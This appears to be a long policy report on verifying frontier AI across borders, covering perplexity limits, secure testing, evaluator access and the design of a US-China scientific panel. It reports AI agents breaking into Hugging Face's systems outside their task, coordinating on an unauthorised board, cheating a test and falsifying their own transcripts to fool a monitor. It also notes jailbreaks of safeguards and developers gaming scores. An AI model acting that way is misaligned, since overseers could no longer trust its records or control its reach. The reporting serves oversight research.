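log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, so its average uncertainty is about that of a choice between two equally likely options.

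The main published values are for text from OpenAI's internal code. The third column assumes natural logarithms, which are the usual choice.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

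The measure has advantages for a panel. A computer can calculate it from a model and a fixed text, so nobody has to grade answers. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute does not. Microsoft's result shows that a second company can run the same measurement. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft used the same test text with OpenAI's permission, and that both companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way.

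Most developers do not share a tokenizer, and a perplexity score depends heavily on how the text is split into tokens. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary alone can lower perplexity. Suppose a text of 1,000 bytes becomes 250 tokens for one model and 200 for another, and that their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. The models predict the whole text equally well, since 250 × 0.80 and 200 × 1.00 are both 200, even though the first has a lower score per token. Dividing by the length in bytes and converting to base-2 logarithms gives 0.29 bits per byte for each. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might need this unit for comparisons.

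The choice of text is harder to correct for. A model trained mainly on code will do better on OpenAI's code than one trained on Chinese literature, even if the second model is more capable in other ways. A panel would need several texts in different languages, and would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly so that developers could not train on them.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi sees little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated these models as nearly equal.

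Nobody knows the minimum value a model can reach, because some of the text is unpredictable. If the minimum were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would close a fifth of the remaining gap, while an equal improvement from 0.70 to 0.66 would close two-fifths. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger advances as models approach the minimum, so a panel could not treat equal improvements as equal increases in risk.

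He also admits that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which value. Perplexity is therefore like a seismic magnitude without a formula for converting it into yield. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic caution from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the amount of test text is small.

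A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse. A company near the limit could submit an older checkpoint or add a little noise to the probabilities, and either would raise the score. The panel would have to confirm that the tested model was the one the company had trained and meant to use, which raises the problems of training records again.

A panel could reasonably collect perplexity before a treaty, because it is simple to measure and one exchange between companies has already taken place. It would be a poor basis for a binding limit unless the panel combined it with compute and tests of finished models. At first, the most reliable comparison would be between successive models from the same company on the same text.

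### Espionage, confidential computing and restricted rooms

The most serious objection is that a foreign scientist who can check a model may also be able to steal it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. Fear of spying also complicated the test ban talks of 1958, but a control post would have recorded waves from a bomb without revealing how to build one, whereas the files that describe a model are enough to run it.

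The objection is weaker for general figures. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical measurements, so sharing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. That seems right for a range of training compute or an average utilisation, but less convincing for one company's latest perplexity score, since Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's score gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

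Confidential computing is one way to test a developer's model without showing the model to the panel or the test questions to the developer. The model and the test run inside a protected part of a chip, which accepts only software that both sides have approved, and both sides receive the result. The chip can also help confirm that the tested model is identical to the one in use.

The weak point of confidential computing is the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of the method to be available soon but warn that existing chips may not resist a well-resourced state. A laboratory in China or the United States might also suspect that a chip designed in the other country contained a backdoor. Confidential computing is probably secure enough for exercises with public models, but it is not yet secure enough for the most valuable ones.

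A restricted room relies on physical control instead. The computers have no outside connection, both sides inspect the equipment, and only a short result leaves the room. A large model might have 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in all. If the only line out of the room carried 1,000 bits a second, copying the model out would take about 500 years.

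Describing a new training method takes far less data than storing a model. A one-page description might contain 24,000 bits, which the same line would carry in 24 seconds, and an inspector could memorize it. Restricted rooms therefore protect a finished model better than they protect the method behind it. To protect the method, the panel would have to keep its members away from the code and let agreed software examine it, answering only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day do this work, but nobody can yet give strong assurances about such a system.

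Both sides would also need to know that the software was running the checks it was supposed to run. Harack and colleagues recommend making the infrastructure transparent while keeping the content of the tests secret. The developer can then look for ways the infrastructure could leak its model, without learning the test questions in advance.

These precautions need testing before anyone relies on them for a valuable model. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could begin with a publicly available model in a restricted room and invite each other's specialists to try to steal it. A successful theft would harm neither side, and the engineers would learn what to repair.

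## Who has access to frontier AI data today

No worldwide panel of scientists has a right to see a frontier developer's unreleased models, training records or incident logs. Outside the company, only a few government testers and some invited researchers see them. Most of this access depends on the developer's consent, so the developer can withdraw it, just as Russia could withhold the radiation data whose sharing it called "strictly voluntary" in 2019.

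### The United Nations panel and its critics

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Two come from the United States, two from China, and one each from Russia and Iran. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. Like an interim panel set up before a treaty is in force, it has an international membership, but it works from evidence that other researchers can also obtain.

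The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July. The panel's task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The resolution that established the panel also confines it to non-military matters, so the report leaves out military AI and any chemical or biological risk that concerns the military. This restriction would be a serious handicap in arms control. The panel could perhaps still advise on a limit on training, since the companies that train frontier models are civilian.

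According to the panel, most governments have little access to data on frontier AI. Its report describes the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic" and finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Other states depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit.

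The main criticism of the panel's preliminary report came within days. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel has not shown that it is independent of industry or states. The panel's report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it bases its own claims about capability largely on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

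METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. It needs developers' cooperation to study anything they have not released.

On the panel's independence from states, Tucker and colleagues note that governments appointed its members from a shortlist by the Secretary-General. They ask whether governments can also filter the panel's text, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The disclaimer in the panel's report partly answers this by stating that the members had full discretion over the content and that the report represents no government's view.

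The disclaimer is less helpful for learning who disagreed about what. It describes a "broad consensus" but includes the caveat that no member has to endorse every point. The test ban talks of 1959 at least left a record of the disputed stations and formulas.

The critics also want more financial disclosure. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

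Proposals for an international AI panel include pooled funding, published minority views and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. These would make the panel easier to trust, but they would not give it any data of its own. As long as developers hold most of the evidence, the panel has to use what they release or leave some of the most important questions unanswered.

The International AI Safety Report is also limited to published research. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. About a hundred experts, chaired by Bengio, write it and control the text. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition, so readers should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

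### Early access for national institutes

Some developers let national institutes test their models before release. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

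Such an agreement may not cover the most important test, that of the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute's experts needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

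In September 2026 the institute lost some of its early access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched further models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested the models.

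A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. That is consistent with the policy if American officials had finished with Astra first, but the British could hardly have planned their work around such a rule.

It is also unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to a request from Washington. British officials quoted by the Financial Times had blamed a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

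The American government can issue orders to AI companies as well as requests. Tucker and colleagues write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had withdrawn its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He confirmed the next day that the institute would again test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

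The reversal came six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. Six weeks is short by the standards of arms control, but if the reports are right, the institute missed two rounds of releases in that time. It can test those models now, but too late to influence the decision to release them.

The test ban network can use stations in other countries when one host stops sending data. The American government has influence over several of the leading AI developers at once, and if a foreign institute lost access to their unreleased models, it could not observe them from anywhere else.

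Several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In their first joint exercise, the members tested a Meta model that anyone could download. This let them compare methods without negotiating for access, much as seismologists practised on earthquakes before the nuclear test ban treaty, but they learned nothing about unreleased models.

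### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records. Their results appeared on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both non-profits.

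The two sides agreed the terms on 29 July. The investigators would answer seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the design of the test had contributed.

OpenAI asked for the last of these and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

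METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could say whether a removal mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

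The investigators received 1.2 million entries, amounting to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the models' reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

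The first batch of transcripts shows why the choice of records matters. The investigators were due to spend only two days at OpenAI, and they began with about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Because that search selected too many attackers, the sample could not show what share of the agents joined in. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They revised their report substantially each time. By the third visit, they also had 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of which were in the first batch.

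They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

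The test did contribute. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task looked for another way to pass. The agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a grader to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done.

Some of them succeeded on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which looked like brief experiments. They found no sign of larger falsifications but could not exclude them, since a successful one might leave no trace. This is a new problem for monitoring because the systems being monitored can alter their own records. Governments have withheld data and disconnected stations, but the underground explosions that seismic stations monitor cannot change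 the recordings.

The investigators tested how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But even if they had traced all 100 messages, as many as 3% of the total could have come from agents missing from the data, because a sample of 100 would miss all such messages about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Many transcripts also had small gaps.

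For other points, they had to rely on OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unedited, and they saw no evidence to the contrary. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not repeat the test under different conditions or find out whether the model would have done something worse.

The agreement also excluded several of the questions governments would most want answered: how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's report cannot confirm or refute that number. A court can order a company to produce documents, a power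 METR did not have when it requested information.

The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and one overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a graph. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later described their output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators saw no deliberate deception but doubted they would have noticed it.

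They also admit that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that investigators lose some independence when they have no right to return.

According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as escaping from a test environment, falsifying results or doing something their users did not want. METR proposes that in future, independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst cases, and that they be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

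### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and records. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work itself and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture does not meet that standard. Anthropic was also discussing pilots in which non-profits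 would use their own money.

The right to publish caused more difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

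Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. This distinction may be hard to keep, because information that would help a competitor can also be what a reader needs to judge a risk.

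OpenAI then signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against the company, and check whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
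- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

This gives outsiders more access than METR had in August. They can receive unreleased models, intermediate checkpoints and training data, and METR can now run the models it studies and set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Apollo Research may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

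Apollo and Transluce still have much less access than an OpenAI employee. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from the interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

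Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that conversations with employees help outsiders find what they have missed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. They knew the process well from their close involvement with METR's August report, but they also had reason to resent the company.

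OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. These points are a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access. thezvi adds that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

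### A legal right in Europe

The European Union has gone furthest in giving outsiders a legal right to test models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission is investigating a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models date from August 2026.

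The Act mainly covers models that a developer has placed on the European market. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model it did not intend to release. The Commission could probably have demanded access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it might have had no right to test the research model, which most of the attackers ran on.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Body | Legal basis | Members | Data access | Right to publish | Who can end the access |
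|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | General Assembly resolution | 40 experts, serving personally | Existing evidence | Members control the text | Nobody, as it has no special access |
| International AI Safety Report | Government mandate after the 2023 summit | About 100 experts | Published research | Writers control the text | Nobody, for the same reason |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements with developers | British government staff | Some models before release | It publishes test results | The developer, or in practice the American government |
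| METR's August investigation | One-off agreement | Three researchers | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research's pilot | Agreement with OpenAI | Six staff | Selected models, training data and employees | Two reports, subject to redaction | OpenAI can withhold items; the pilot lasts four months |
| European Commission | AI Act | Officials and appointed experts | Documents and models covered by the Act | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | EU legislators |

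The first two bodies are the most international and have the least access. METR and Apollo have seen, or will see, far more of a developer's work, but each works with one American company on a short list of questions.

### What governments have promised

At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping that promise.

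An auditor under this accord would have no agreed standard to apply. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so a company could pass audits of its individual models without anyone having tested for a similar incident.

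Several of these commitments have only partly come into effect.

| Commitment | What exists | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Four signed agreements with a limited scope | Continuing, employee-like access |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | A first evaluator, named in September | Settled standards for access, reporting and funding |
| White House accord | Six companies' signatures, and pilots at OpenAI | Independent assessment at all six |
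| British early access | Washington's permission, restored in October | Any assurance that it will last |
| American-Chinese incident channel | An apparent agreement between the governments | Regular reports from companies to fill it |

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for developers and has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". But on 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The announcement is weaker than a law, and it is uncertain what would happen to a company that did not report.

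Britain wants to act as an "honest broker" between governments. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, and he plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. LBC expects this to cause friction with Washington. Britain also needs American permission to test American models, which weakens its position as a broker.

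China's government has been more favourable to international rules in general. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and it supports the United Nations as the main forum for governing the technology. But these positions do not commit it to limiting the training of frontier models, admitting foreign scientists to Chinese laboratories or sharing data.

The incident channel that the United States and China discussed in September could let them exchange information more directly, but its reports would go to officials. Scientists would see the reports only if both governments agreed to share them.

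## How to design an interim panel for frontier AI

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI but had settled very little. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They were also setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The two leaders also favoured some minimal safeguards, but Trump admitted they had not discussed definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit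 ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Testing methods and incident warnings are at least concrete enough for a scientific panel to work on. Those drafting its mandate would first have to agree on what the panel should find out.

### The question

A narrow question is about one fact that an outsider can check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, an engineering firm building such checks, gives examples. A developer might claim that certain computers only run finished models and train no new ones, or that the model its own researchers use has passed agreed tests. But a panel could confirm every such claim while the real danger lay elsewhere.

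A broad question, such as whether a model is safe, is closer to what ministers want to know. But the scientists would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the experts of 1958 avoided having to do. Governments could also ask for a survey of methods, as they asked VEREX for one on biological weapons. Hardly anyone would object to a survey, but it probably wouldn't change anyone's mind.

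Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people which topics an official US-China dialogue on AI safety should cover. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in earlier talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. They rated twelve topics for importance and for the chance of real progress. The former officials saw a better than even chance of real progress only on nuclear risk and on using new models to close security holes in open-source software. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics included AI help with chemical and biological weapons, and risks from non-state groups.

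The respondents were Kimmel's own contacts or people referred to him, so the ratings are only a rough guide. Still, the low scores from people who had negotiated with Beijing are a reason to start small. Software vulnerabilities are also a better subject for a panel than biological weapons. The code is public and the test can use vulnerabilities that programmers have already fixed, whereas a test of weapons knowledge would show each government what the other worries about.

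The mandate should also specify in advance what test results would mean. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a dispute among researchers about this. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He would start from evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and design practical tests from there. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe.

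The panel does not have to decide between these positions, but it needs to know which one its readers will apply. In 1988 an American official treated the lack of proof of Soviet compliance as a sign of a likely violation. A panel could easily publish a result that Washington reads as a finding of compliance and Beijing reads as an allegation of a violation.

### The members

Government delegates, like those of 1958, can bring data but may also be acting on instructions. Independent scientists, like those on the UN panel, have nothing to offer in return for access. As a compromise, each government could nominate six people and the other side could choose three of them. This would keep official backing and make it harder to send only loyalists, although a determined government could still nominate six loyalists.

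Much of the relevant expertise is in companies, universities and safety organisations. Kimmel suggests that the US government ask them for public comments, as it did before setting up its new Board of Trade with China. Company engineers would be useful as advisers, but a full member from one company might have to judge an incident at a competitor.

The panel needs at least one member from outside the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a governing council that starts with these two countries, because fewer members can change the rules faster. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. Two members may be enough for a political council, but a scientific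 panel also needs somebody to keep sealed data and run blind tests, and neither rival would trust the other to do this. Norway, which supplied the seismologists' scientific secretary, would be a natural candidate.

### The data and their legal form

Each side could share data voluntarily, choosing what to hand over and when. This would be the quickest option to set up but also the easiest to stop, as Russia showed in 2019 when its radiation stations stopped sending data. National laws requiring companies to supply the data would be more dependable, but they take time to pass and the Trump administration opposes binding rules. Provisional application isn't possible because there is no AI treaty to apply.

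The remaining option is a political memorandum with a schedule of data deliveries. Governments can weaken such a text considerably, as the Wyoming memorandum on chemical weapons shows, but small monthly deliveries would at least make any weakening visible early. The memorandum could also require sixty days' notice of withdrawal, as the provisional trade agreement of 1948 did, and state that a government that withdraws must still deliver any data already due.

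The wording needs care because the governments do not yet use the same terms. In separate accounts published after the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

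Kimmel recalls a worse case from 2015, when the two countries agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of" giving their companies an advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so nobody could enforce the agreement. A memorandum for the panel should therefore be one text in both languages and define its terms by what an outsider can observe. For example, it should say "the model reached a computer outside the test network" rather than "the model was misused."

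### Secrets

The safest course is to use only public material, but the panel would then learn nothing about the newest models. A panel could also examine sensitive material on the host's premises and leave it there. The risk is that the host can keep or destroy the evidence after a quarrel. Iran, for example, withheld camera recordings.

The remaining option is to deposit encrypted copies in a third country, with a key that works only if both governments take part. Neither government could read the other's files alone or destroy the only copy, but either could refuse to help decrypt the files. The third country would also become a target for spies. In the first year, the panel could limit the deposit to incident reports and electricity records and exclude models.

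### Disagreement

The panel could report by consensus, but this encourages vague wording. It could instead publish separate national statements, as in 1959, but these hide differences within each side. The Group of Scientific Experts did both, with a joint main text and national appendices.

Signed individual opinions would reveal more. Suppose a panel has three American, three Chinese and three third-country members, and the Americans and Chinese split three against three. There are ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, and only one puts all the Americans on the same side. If nationality had no influence, the split would therefore follow national lines one time in ten. One such split proves little, but three in a row would happen by chance only one time in a thousand. Readers could then reasonably suspect instructions from home, or at least that scientists trained in the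 same country shared the same assumptions.

A Chinese or American scientist who publicly sides with the other country may be penalized for it later. Anonymity would protect members somewhat, but readers could then no longer tell whether the panel had split over the science or along national lines.

### Publication

Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which let the host remove confidential information but not an unfavourable finding, are a reasonable compromise for the panel's reports. Requiring governments to approve every report would protect secrets but would also let either government bury a finding. Few hosts, however, would give anything sensitive to a panel that could publish whatever it liked. The panel should add a deadline to these terms, so that a report is published after, say, thirty days even if the host has not replied.

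Lucid Computing, a start-up that tests verification equipment, has accepted a stricter rule for its work. According to Amodo, a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. A panel could follow this rule when it tests its own methods, because those tests would not put any host's secrets at risk.

Each statement should also report any weak signals and what the panel could not have detected. The test ban organisation's first statement on the alleged Chinese test left out two tiny events, and China presented that statement as proof of its innocence.

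### Refused access

A political crisis may be more likely to cause a refusal than anything in the data. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such emergencies, but according to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

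If one government refuses access, the panel could let the other suspend its own deliveries until access resumes. This would give both governments a reason to keep sending data, but one quarrel could close the panel within a week. The panel could instead refer the refusal to ministers, who might have ordered it. Or it could publish a list, on fixed dates, of what was due, what arrived and the host's stated reason for any gap.

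The list is the weakest response but probably the best one for a panel without powers, because it does not depend on anyone's decision during a crisis. The third-country members could keep working on data they already had. If a gap lasted too long for anyone to reconstruct what had happened, the panel would have to say so, as the nuclear inspectors did in Iran.

### The published proposals

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, CNA reports. Containment means limiting what a model can reach from where it runs. The body would set standards and keep a registry of incidents, and developers would initially keep such models disconnected from outside networks. The signatories want governments and experts to help design the body,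 and their letter gives it no legal authority.

CNA describes a registry of "significant" incidents, while BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) describes a requirement that developers report every incident in which containment failed. If developers report only significant incidents, they must judge which ones qualify, and they have an interest in understating significance. A panel would do better to collect reports of every failure and judge their significance itself.

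An incident registry would be useful even if the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, as Yann LeCun thinks. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the call for international oversight, and he thinks the incidents do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence. The signatories concede that some recent cases were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the registry with the study of aviation accidents, from which the whole industry learns, as Arab48 (2026) reports. He added that countries can report incidents together without adopting the same regulations.

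The MIRI draft of November 2025 goes much further. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so even a new run of that size would be prohibited. Owners could not keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

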